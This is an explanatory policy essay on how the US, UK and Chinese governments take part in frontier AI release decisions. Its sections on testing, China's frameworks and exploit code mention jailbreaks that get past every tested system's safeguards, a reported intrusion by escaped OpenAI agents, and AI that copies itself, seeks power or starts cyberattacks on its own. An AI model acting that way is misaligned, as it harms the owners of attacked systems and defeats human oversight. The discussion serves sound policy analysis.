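# Government involvement in release decisions for powerful AI, by risk domain

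## Release decisions and the ways a government can take part in them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Each time a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind finishes one, it faces a release decision, which covers who may use the model, in what form, with which safeguards and from when. Until recently companies made these decisions alone. Since 2023 governments, especially those of the US and UK, have taken a growing part. They have tested models before public release, asked companies to hold models back and approved lists of users. In 2026 the US government went further and forced models offline.

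Officials and researchers sort the severe harms that worry them into risk domains, based on how the harm occurs. The four that matter most for release decisions are cyber (break-ins and attacks on computer systems), biological weapons, chemical weapons, and autonomous execution. In autonomous execution, a model carries out a long series of actions on real systems without a person approving each step.

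### What a company decides, and what it can take back

The form of a release largely determines what anyone can change afterwards. With company-hosted access, the model stays on computers the company controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The company can monitor those requests, add a filter, close an account or switch the model off. In an open-weights release, the company publishes the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can download them and run a copy. Nobody can recall those copies, and anyone running one can remove its protections.

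Companies disagree about which form of release is right. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, describes the two positions as they stood in 2023. Advocates of open release argued that it makes developers accountable and lets many outsiders find safety problems. Advocates of structured access, in which users reach the model only through controls that the company runs, pointed to misuse by malicious actors. Both camps also had commercial reasons for their view.

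Decisions about who can use a model, what safeguards it has and when it is released affect one another. Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse of a model's abilities, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring or identity checks. A company can offer a model with light safeguards to a few organisations it has vetted, and the same model with heavy safeguards to everyone else. It can also give the model to the people who maintain important software some weeks before the public gets it, so that they can use it to look for flaws in that software and repair them first.

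Staged release gives access to a small group and then widens it in steps. A model usually begins in internal use, where only the company's staff can access it. At this stage the company can shut the model down, unless someone has stolen the weights. A thief would be in the same position as someone who had downloaded an open model.

Trusted partners come next. These are organisations that get a restricted model before others do, usually to strengthen their defences. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Anthropic gave partners its Mythos cybersecurity model through an initiative called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. A company can cancel a partner's access, but the partner keeps what it has learned, which is the purpose of giving defenders early access.

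General access opens the hosted model to the public or to any paying customer. The company can still withdraw the model or tighten its filters, though this somewhat disrupts everyone who relies on it. Withdrawal stops future use, but a user who has already obtained a working attack program keeps it.

Some companies publish the weights later, and others publish them from the start. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assessed it, according to CAISI's page on the NIST website. The page is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the name CAISI took later in 2026. Such an assessment can inform people who are considering using the model,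 but it cannot recall copies of the weights. A government that wants a say over open weights therefore needs it before publication, whereas with a hosted model it can still have some effect after release.

### Six degrees of involvement

Governments can take part in a release decision in six ways, which run from the weakest to the strongest.

1. *Being told.* The company informs officials, who need do nothing more. On 9 October 2026 President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).
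2. *Testing.* Officials examine the model, before release or after it. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
3. *Advising or asking for delay.* Officials suggest changes or ask the company to wait, and the company may refuse. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers until it had taken steps to secure US systems, a request described in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).
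4. *Choosing who gets access.* Officials approve or reject particular users. In July 2026 the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists came to need government approval, as Constantin wrote, relaying a report by the broadcaster CNBC.
5. *Licensing.* The law forbids release without government permission, as it forbids the sale of a new medicine in most countries until a regulator approves it. The United States has no such rule for frontier models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, stops short of licensing, according to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
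6. *Ordering withdrawal.* The government makes a company end access that it has already given. The same briefing mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to frontier AI with advanced cyber abilities.

Testing a model gives officials information about it but not the power to stop its release. People often confuse testing with licensing, and news reports that a government "vets" models add to the confusion. Most of the arrangements made since 2023 do not include a veto. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade body, described the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, as an evaluator, not a regulator, and said that developers still decide whether to release their systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out that the agreements under which the two companies began to share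 models with the US government are not legally binding.

The testers also have a scientific reason for caution. In its advice on third-party evaluation, the AI Security Institute judged the field too young for independent tests to certify that a system is safe. A licensing body would have to certify something very similar, so anyone who wants to turn today's testing into licensing must either explain what has changed in the science or accept permits based on weaker assurance.

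A government can have more influence than its formal powers suggest, though. The White House called participation in the partner-list arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's two sources said the administration was dictating who got access. A company that depends on official goodwill may treat a request much like an order. The September request about British testers reportedly began and ended with decisions in Washington. According to The Straits Times, the administration in effect told American developers in October that they could again share models with AISI before release.

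### What a government test measures

A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and a tester who sees only the refusal learns little about what would happen if the safeguards failed. Developers therefore frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST. Tests of these models measure the underlying ability, which is roughly what someone could use after stealing the weights or getting past the safeguards.

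Other tests leave the safeguards in place and attack them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that when it examined publicly available language models in April 2024, even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get past a model's protections, worked. Protections have since improved, but after two years of testing, every system AISI had examined could still be bypassed in some way, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Safeguards on a hosted model make misuse slower and harder, and a company that relies on them is assuming that the delay will give it enough time to notice the misuse.

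Measuring the ability itself is difficult. The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs sets of automated tasks, which are quick enough to use shortly before a release. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* reported that these often fail to show the most a model can do, so the institute adds "expert probing", in which teams of cyber and AI specialists work with the model directly. A high score in an automated test is good evidence that a model has the ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Outside experts might also receive an early version of a model that the company then continues to train, as Ee and O'Brien noted.

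A useful measure of how dangerous a release would be is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available to them. Measuring the model's ability is not enough, even if the measurement is correct, because a search engine may offer the same help. AISI's research agenda describes the basic method for measuring uplift, in which researchers give one group an AI model and another only the internet, set both the same task, and compare the results. The result depends on whom they recruit, because a model might help a novice a great deal and an expert hardly at all, or the reverse if only the expert knows what to ask.

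Officials have not yet agreed on how to run such studies. On 24 November 2026, NIST published a first draft of guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and invited comments until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.) By then his administration had been approving users for some months.

To turn a measurement into a decision, a company or government needs a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards or a review. Executive Order 14409 relies on such a threshold. It directs agencies to set up a classified benchmarking process that determines whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Some other rules use the amount of computation spent on training, which is easier to count but is a weaker indicator of what the model can do.

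### How the testing bodies came about

The American side began with promises. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, covers only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, GPT-4 and Claude 2 included. For major public releases of such models the companies promised red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses, by their own staff and by outsiders. They undertook to give significant attention to:

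- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lower barriers to designing or acquiring a weapon
- cyber abilities, including the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, with a reminder that these also help defenders
- the effects of connecting models to tools and other systems, including control of physical systems
- the capacity of a model to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

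The companies' commitments already cover, in some form, all four of the risk domains that now draw governments into release decisions. They also cover bias, which belongs to a different kind of policy. The companies promised to guard unreleased weights as core intellectual property. They agreed to red-team their models for dangers, but did not say how they would act on the findings. Ee and O'Brien observed that the text sets no rule for deciding when to publish weights and does not require senior executives to see the red-team results before approving a release.

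Britain built the first large testing body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where a number of countries and the leading AI companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, according to AISI's description of its methods. That month the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the institute's purpose in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). By the following spring the institute had tested a frontier model before its deployment. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the companies that have worked with it on tests of their most advanced models. The institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

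AISI's research agenda lists six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (including chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and the manipulation of people by AI. AISI offers developers its findings as an "independent technical partner", and its leverage comes from developers wanting them.

The United States followed with its own AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after public release. It planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

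Under President Trump the institute became CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticised "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, and gave the renamed centre the job of evaluating AI abilities that may threaten national security. It told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This list drops bias and any explicit mention of autonomy, which AISI treats as a separate domain. The centre must also guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which is an awkward duty because it may also have to report problems with American products.

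Testing expanded under the new name. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government may take part. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* noted that CAISI had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities. Five of the leading American developers had now agreed to give the government early access to their models, but none of the announcements mentions a government power to block a release.

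CAISI is small for this work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its evaluations, and Congress had been asking why since August. Its officials had also begun to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as a reason for bringing the centre's leadership closer, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others expect that being nearer the president will bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

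## Rules about what a model may say and rules about what it may enable

The 2023 voluntary commitments listed bias alongside biological weapons, and the Commerce Department later left bias out of CAISI's duties. The two concerns call for different kinds of rule, and much of the argument over state involvement depends on whether a government can keep them separate.

A content-policy control, such as a ban on generating praise for a terrorist group, limits what a model may say or show because the rulemaker considers the expression itself harmful or unlawful. A consequence-based control limits access to an ability because using it can cause severe harm outside the conversation. For example, a rule might let only vetted defenders use a model that can break into hospital networks, even if the rulemaker doesn't object to anything the model writes.

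Rules about what a model may say and rules about what it may enable are enforced in much the same way, so an outsider cannot tell them apart by looking at the engineering. A company that wants to block certain answers usually trains the model to refuse or adds a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories and blocks some of them. The classifier might look for insults to a religion or for steps in growing a dangerous virus. The two kinds of rules differ in their purpose and in how success is judged. A filter against insults works if fewer insults appear, but a filter against virus protocols may block nearly every direct question and still fail, because a patient user can piece the method together from harmless-looking questions or get it from another model.

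### Five questions to ask of a rule

Content rules address harm that comes from reading or seeing a model's output, or from what people come to believe afterwards. Consequence-based rules address harm that occurs only when somebody acts on the output, such as by running a program or mixing chemicals. This extra step can be an argument for early control, but also against it, since the police may catch a would-be poisoner when he buys the ingredients. Autonomous execution removes the step, because the model acts on real systems itself.

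Whether a harm can be undone mainly affects when a government has reason to step in. Nobody can reverse a death or recall a spreading virus, whereas a publisher can correct a false statement or delete an image, although the correction may reach fewer people and the humiliation may last. A government gains less from reviewing a model before release if a court can largely put things right later.

The two kinds of rule also tend to protect different people. A user who dislikes a chatbot's opinions can close it or choose another, an option that patients don't have when their hospital's computers fail. The division isn't clean, however, since defamation and racial abuse also hurt people who never used the model.

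Moral and political opinion affects where officials set the threshold in a consequence-based rule, and in a content rule it also affects the measurement. Two testers with opposite politics can agree on whether a model got into a locked server, though they may disagree about how large a risk of break-ins is worth accepting in return for a useful product. They will probably not agree on whether the model's answer about abortion is biased.

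It is easier to show that a content rule works than that a consequence-based rule does. An inspector can put a thousand questions to a model, read the answers and count the violations. A consequence-based rule works if fewer people suffer severe harm than would have without it. Severe attacks are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that the rule works, and researchers have to rely on indirect evidence such as uplift studies.

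### Hard cases, and where to draw the line

The table applies the first four questions to some awkward cases.

| Case | How the harm comes about | Can anyone undo it? | Do non-users suffer? | Does judging it depend on opinion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon instructions | A reader follows them | No, if people die | Yes | Very little |
| Working exploit code | Someone runs it on a target | Sometimes | Yes | Very little |
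| Chatbot that encourages suicide | A user comes to act on its words | No | Mainly the user, then the family | Somewhat |
| False reports that start a riot | Many readers believe them and act | Partly | Yes | Heavily |
| Theft of data | An intruder copies files | No | Yes | Very little |
| Power cut | An intruder shuts equipment down | Usually, except for deaths | Yes | Very little |

Weapon instructions are text that someone may want only out of curiosity, but they can also let a reader do something he could not do before. This added ability is called uplift. An encyclopedia entry on how nerve agents affect the body gives almost no help in making one. A model that tells a novice why his last attempt failed and what to change gives much more. A rule against every mention of nerve agents would therefore be a content rule, even if its drafters were concerned about weapons. A consequence-based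 rule has to depend on how much uplift the text provides, which makes it narrower and harder to write.

Exploit code, which uses a software flaw to attack a system, is also text, but it works without anyone having to believe it. Defenders want the same capability. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse a July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work. This is a reason to control who gets the capability rather than restrict the text itself. It does not settle the legal position, since American courts have treated some code as protected speech.

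A simple rule that covers physical harms and excludes digital ones works poorly for chatbots that encourage suicide. They contribute to a physical, irreversible harm, but they do so through persuasion and often dependence, and the main victim is the user. An old, cheap model can do this, so a review reserved for the most capable models would miss many of the dangerous products. Age limits, design duties and liability fit the problem better. China has taken roughly this approach with its ban on AI partners for minors, which the newsletter AI Safety in China covered in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* lists three subjects of new Chinese rules in July 2026: human-like AI, ethics, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks.

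The physical rule also fails for riots. A false report may lead people to burn shops and kill one another, and the victims may never have seen it. But to hold a model back on this ground, officials would have to decide which reports are false and how far a false report, rather than an old grievance, caused a riot. They would often be judging criticism of themselves. Despite this difficulty, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats harmful manipulation as a serious risk.

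Data theft poses the opposite problem for the rule. A stolen list of informants can get people killed, while an hour without electricity may hurt nobody, even though a power cut sounds graver because it is physical. Stealing data and cutting power also take much the same skills. An intruder who controls a network can often copy the files or switch off the machines, so a tester who has watched a model gain that control has learned most of what matters about either danger.

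Chinese officials and scholars have noticed the same overlap. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a guidance document from a Chinese standards committee, warns that security risks in cyberspace are spreading into the physical world as AI becomes more closely connected to it. It also describes agents that start a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, told China Daily that what agents do in virtual space now has tangible effects in the real world (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

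A better line depends on whether the harm needs an audience. A government has a consequence-based reason to intervene in a release if all of these hold:

- The model gives someone, or the model itself, a practical ability to cause severe harm.
- The harm falls on people who did not agree to run the risk.
- The harm would follow whatever the public thought of the model's words.
- A tester can establish the ability without ruling on anyone's opinions.

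Exploit code, data theft and attacks on the power supply fall inside this line when the harm is severe enough, as do weapon instructions that give real uplift. Encouragement of suicide and falsehoods that start riots fall outside it and are left to other laws, which may be strict.

The line has weaknesses. Phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password, works through belief, yet it clearly belongs with cyberattacks. Rules about what a model may enable can still cover it, because the trick is only a way into the system and recognizing a fake bank email doesn't require a political view. A model that could reliably persuade whole populations would be a harder case, because it might cause more damage than most computer intrusions and this version of the line would still exclude it. People who expect such a model soon have good reason to reject the line or add an exception.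 Someone also has to define "severe" with a number or a description, which no definition of the two kinds of control provides.

### China's filing system

China is the main example of a state that controls AI services before their public launch, and its officials designed that control around content. They began with recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what app users see next. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* recounts that rules introduced in March 2022 required some providers to file details of their algorithms within ten working days of starting a service. This requirement applied to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that they can shape what people think or get them to act together.

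The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services followed in July 2023. The draft required every provider to apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final text applies the assessment to services with the same power over public opinion or social mobilisation. Providers of these services must also file their algorithms. AGORA's English text of the rules, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, lists national security and the public interest among their purposes. But Zou, in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, singles out the safety and security of information content as a concern of the measures.

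The measures do not apply to technology that provides no service to the public. This exemption is sensible for a content rule, because text cannot incite people who never see it, but it would be a serious gap in a consequence-based rule. A company could build a model with strong attack abilities and use it internally without being covered by the measures.

A provider that runs its own model goes through a procedure called filing, while one that builds an application on a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter procedure called registration. By the end of 2024, providers had filed 302 services and registered 105 applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. By 30 June 2026, the totals were 988 and 598, according to regulator figures reported in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a page by the consultancy AppInChina.

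In practice, "filing" looks closer to licensing than to the mildest of the six degrees of involvement, in which a company only tells officials something. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise treats the process as getting a chatbot approved by regulators. ChinaTalk's informants commonly found the procedures poorly formalised and constantly changing, which probably gives officials more discretion than the written rules suggest.

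#### What the national standard tests

The Interim Measures are fairly abstract, so companies look to a technical standard for what they must show. The current one, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. An English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), shows that its drafters aimed it mainly at services that can shape public opinion and meant it to support filing and registration. They listed 31 risks:

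- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, false and harmful information, and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, sex, age or health
- five commercial violations, among them infringing intellectual property and disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation, loss of privacy and danger to physical or mental health
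- two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services such as medical information

To test a model, the provider first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might draw out risky answers. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them on core values or discrimination. A tester then asks the model at least 1,000 questions from the bank. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

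A further test covers refusals. The provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and the tester tries at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. To pass, a general-purpose chatbot therefore has to answer questions about politics, and its answers have to be acceptable. A 2024 forerunner of the standard, which CSET also translated, included guidelines on how to answer questions about the political system and Chinese history.

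The 31 risks do not explicitly include weapon-building, cyberattack or loss of human control. A tester might count a nerve-agent recipe as a danger to physical health or as promotion of terrorism, but the standard does not require testers to ask the model for one. The pass marks also suit harm that builds up over millions of answers, where cutting the bad ones to one in ten is some progress. If a model gave out a working weapon design one time in ten, anyone who wanted the design could get it by asking repeatedly.

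The Chinese standard and the American tests also measure different things. Chinese testers examine what a model says when it behaves as its developer trained it to. CAISI examines what a model can do, often with its safeguards reduced. A company could pass either test and fail the other. CSET found it unclear how enforceable the Chinese standard's stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly companies replace their models.

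#### Weapons and loss of control arrive later

Chinese policy first addressed severe harm from AI through guidance. In September 2024 TC260, the committee responsible for the national standard, released the first AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's direction. According to The Straits Times, it was the first to explicitly describe a future loss of control, in which AI obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power.

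*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, covers catastrophic risks more fully, including those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework notes that the broad data used in training may include basic weapons knowledge, and that some models can also look up documents. In a passage quoted by China Daily, it says extremists or terrorists could exploit these abilities to acquire know-how and even to make and use weapons. Its proposed remedies include removing sensitive weapons data from training sets and adding "circuit breakers" that let people stop a system in an extreme situation. It also warns that open-weight models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

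Removing training data can limit both what a model says and what it enables, and a single committee's work uses it for both. Under the national standard, a provider may not use a data source if more than 5% of the sampled material is "illegal and unhealthy". Under Framework 2.0, a provider should keep weapons data out. The standard's 5% tolerance makes sense for the general tone of a training set, but it makes little sense for weapons, because a handful of papers might contain the missing step.

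The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer observe that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they expect that emphasis to continue. Later documents have narrowed the gap somewhat. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines under which developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Framework 3.0, released in September 2026, includes the principle that AI should always remain under human control. It is not mandatory either, though Wen expects regulators to use it as a benchmark.

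Legislators have been slower. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but created no new binding duties for developers. It describes the clause as a policy signal and notes that it does not directly address the use of AI for cyberattacks. Another obstacle is that testing for cyberattack ability requires specialists, while an inspector can check a content rule with a question bank and some careful readers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the United States, bodies with authority over AI lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models.

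China has a large and fairly strict system for controlling what models say to the public, and a growing body of advice about what they might enable. Its filing system is part of the controls on what models say, so citing it as a precedent for reviewing dangerous abilities would be a mistake. The two kinds of review are administratively similar, though, which is why the filing system worries people who care about free expression.

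### Can a narrow power stay narrow?

One argument for letting the government hold back a model only over severe consequences is that this protects speech. If officials must show that a model can, for example, take over a company's network, its developer can repeat the test and dispute the result. The rule gives officials no way to hold back a model because they dislike its politics. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took a similar position when he told CAISI to keep to demonstrable risks.

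Sceptics reply that safety powers tend to spread, partly because a word like "security" can be read so broadly. The Chinese standard, for example, lists endangering national security in the same item as harming the national image. The Chinese language makes it easier to move from safety to security, because one word, *anquan*, means both. CSET's translators used "safety" in the standard's title, where the drafters' own English version had "security".

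A more practical worry is that once companies routinely show officials their models before release and add filters when asked, officials can easily ask them to filter one more topic. Officials may not even need a written rule, because a company that wants a quick and friendly review can guess what would please them. Secrecy makes this worse. The main advantage of a consequence-based rule is that outsiders can repeat the test, but they can't repeat a classified one such as the test in Executive Order 14409.

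The Chinese experience supports the sceptics less than it first seems to. China built its content controls first and added rules on weapons and loss of control later, so it offers no example of what they fear, a safety power turning into censorship. It does show one regulator pursuing both aims, and some of its newer instruments mix them. A draft standard for classifying AI applications covers physical safety, influence on people's thinking and ethical harm together, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*.

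A smaller example comes from the United States, where the government dropped bias from its list of risks when the administration changed. Supporters of a limited power should welcome the shorter list, but a later administration could lengthen it in the same way.

The sceptics are right that calling a power "safety" does not stop officials from using it to control what models say. The protection has to come from what officials must prove, and to whom. Their opinions will have little influence if they must show that a model can do something dangerous and someone independent can check. If their evidence is a set of answers they find objectionable, they are regulating content. Listing the dangerous abilities in a statute would also help, since officials would then need the legislature's consent to extend the list.

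### The 2025 order on "woke AI"

An American example allows a test of the distinction outside China. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the text of which is in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It concerns the large language models that federal agencies buy. Agencies may procure only models that developers have built according to two principles:

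- *Truth-seeking.* The model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- *Ideological neutrality.* The model should be nonpartisan and should not alter its answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

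If a vendor breaks the contract's terms and does not fix the breach within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the judgments it has built into the model, for instance by sharing the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model). Trump gave the White House budget office 120 days to write detailed guidance and told it to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

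This is a content-policy control on almost all of the five questions. The harm lies in what the model says. Trump's examples were an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, a model that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements, and a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. A better answer can correct most such errors, and the person misled is usually the one who asked. The evidence of compliance is outputs and documents.

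The two principles differ in how much they depend on opinion. A tester can check whether a picture of the American Founders has the right people in it. Neutrality is harder to test because the order's definition of DEI includes ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and Americans disagree about whether those are dogmas or findings. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities deeply concerning. A dispute of that kind is unlikely over whether a model can break into a server.

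Trump also left room for exceptions for national security systems. If slanted answers were a severe danger, those would be odd systems to exempt.

The order is weak evidence that safety powers spread. It is a rule about purchasing, and any company may still release a model that fails both principles. Trump urged caution about regulating how models work when companies sell them to private customers. He gave CAISI no part in the scheme and did not mention review before release. The administration used different instruments to seek influence over what models say and information about what they can do.

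The sceptics do have some grounds for concern, though. A developer may find it cheaper to train one model for every customer than to keep a separate version for the government, in which case the government's purchase conditions would also affect the model the public gets. By the summer of 2026, the administration that had set out its views on how models should talk about race and sex was also approving the partner lists for the most capable cyber models, and some companies wanted both the contracts and the approvals.

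## The argument for state involvement, premise by premise

A rule limited to severe consequences keeps officials away from opinions, but that alone is no reason to involve them in release decisions. The developer knows its own model best and has a reputation to protect. The case for bringing in the state anyway has five premises:

1. A release can add materially to the risk of severe harm.
2. The harm falls largely on outsiders whom the developer could not compensate.
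3. Nobody can undo some releases.
4. The state has intelligence, defensive means or legal powers that the developer lacks.
5. The state's involvement prevents more harm than it causes.

All five premises have to hold for a given release. The argument fails, for example, if a model is dangerous but officials have nothing useful to add. The premises also don't settle how far the state should go, and in June 2026 two leading developers gave different answers within eight days of each other. OpenAI proposed a compulsory test by CAISI before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a clause-by-clause commentary on that proposal, points out that CAISI could not block a release under it and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for the government to have the power to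 block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests.

### Does the release add to the risk?

Marginal risk is the risk one release adds to what already exists. Like uplift, it depends on the alternatives, which here include every model already released.

A July 2026 test suggests one way to look for what a release adds. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one part of the test, models attacked a simulated company network through a long chain of steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for cyber work, reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. For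 someone who wanted a model outside its developer's control, K3 therefore added the progress from step 11 to step 17. This gain is larger than it sounds, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3's safeguards did not hinder such use.

Sceptics can fairly say that completing the steps of an attack on a test network is not the same as causing harm. A real attacker also needs a target, a way in, a way to turn access into money or damage, and some luck to avoid being noticed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI abilities. They are writing about society at large, but criminal gangs are also organisations, and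 many are probably slow to change.

I think this objection is weaker for harm than for benefits. A hospital system gains from AI only when thousands of people change how they work, but a few competent attackers can do a great deal of damage even if no other criminals change what they do. But the objection does limit the premise to a minority of releases, because most are modest updates that add almost nothing to what people can do with existing models. Somebody has to show that a given model belongs to that minority.

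### Harm to people who never chose the risk

A developer collects the revenue from a release but bears only the harm that a court can make it pay for. Economists call the rest of the harm an externality. The classic remedy is liability, which lets the developer release what it likes but makes it pay for the damage. Its advantages over review are that the developer can use everything it knows about the model and officials don't have to predict anything. OpenAI's proposal includes liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour (a rule that would protect any company that had followed the prescribed steps). Khan observes that the proposal states this as a single principle and leaves others to develop a workable standard.

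Liability doesn't work well when a company can cause more damage than it can pay for. A hypothetical company worth $20 billion whose model contributes to $500 billion of damage could pay at most 4% of the total, so it has little financial reason to worry about the other 96%. Money also can't compensate people who were killed. Victims who sue would have to prove which model the attacker used, and a court might decide that the attacker alone was responsible.

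Compulsory insurance partly solves this problem, since an insurer with its own money at stake will inspect the company and charge more for careless releases. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are hardly any for powerful AI. They also rely on losses happening at different times, as house fires usually do, and a single flaw in widely used software could hit thousands of policyholders in one day.

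Liability and insurance therefore work well for frequent, moderate harm but poorly for the rare, enormous harm that the case for review depends on.

Outsiders also receive many of the benefits. If a delayed model would have helped a small company repair its software, the delay harms that company, which has no more say in the decision than the victims of an attack do.

### Releases that nobody can undo

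This premise holds for open weights. But a company can withdraw a hosted model, so officials could let companies release such models and step in only if something goes wrong. They would then act on evidence instead of forecasts and make fewer mistakes.

Amodei accepts that this was once the right approach. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the form of the risks was too unclear for good rules, so Anthropic supported only transparency laws. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding regulation like the kind that covers aircraft.

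Waiting is safe only if the early harm is small and somebody notices it. An intruder may sit in a network for months before anyone finds out, and an engineered disease may spread to several countries before doctors recognise it. Switching off the model at that point prevents the next attack but not the current one. The release of a hosted model can be reversed, so for these models the premise depends on the harm being irreversible.

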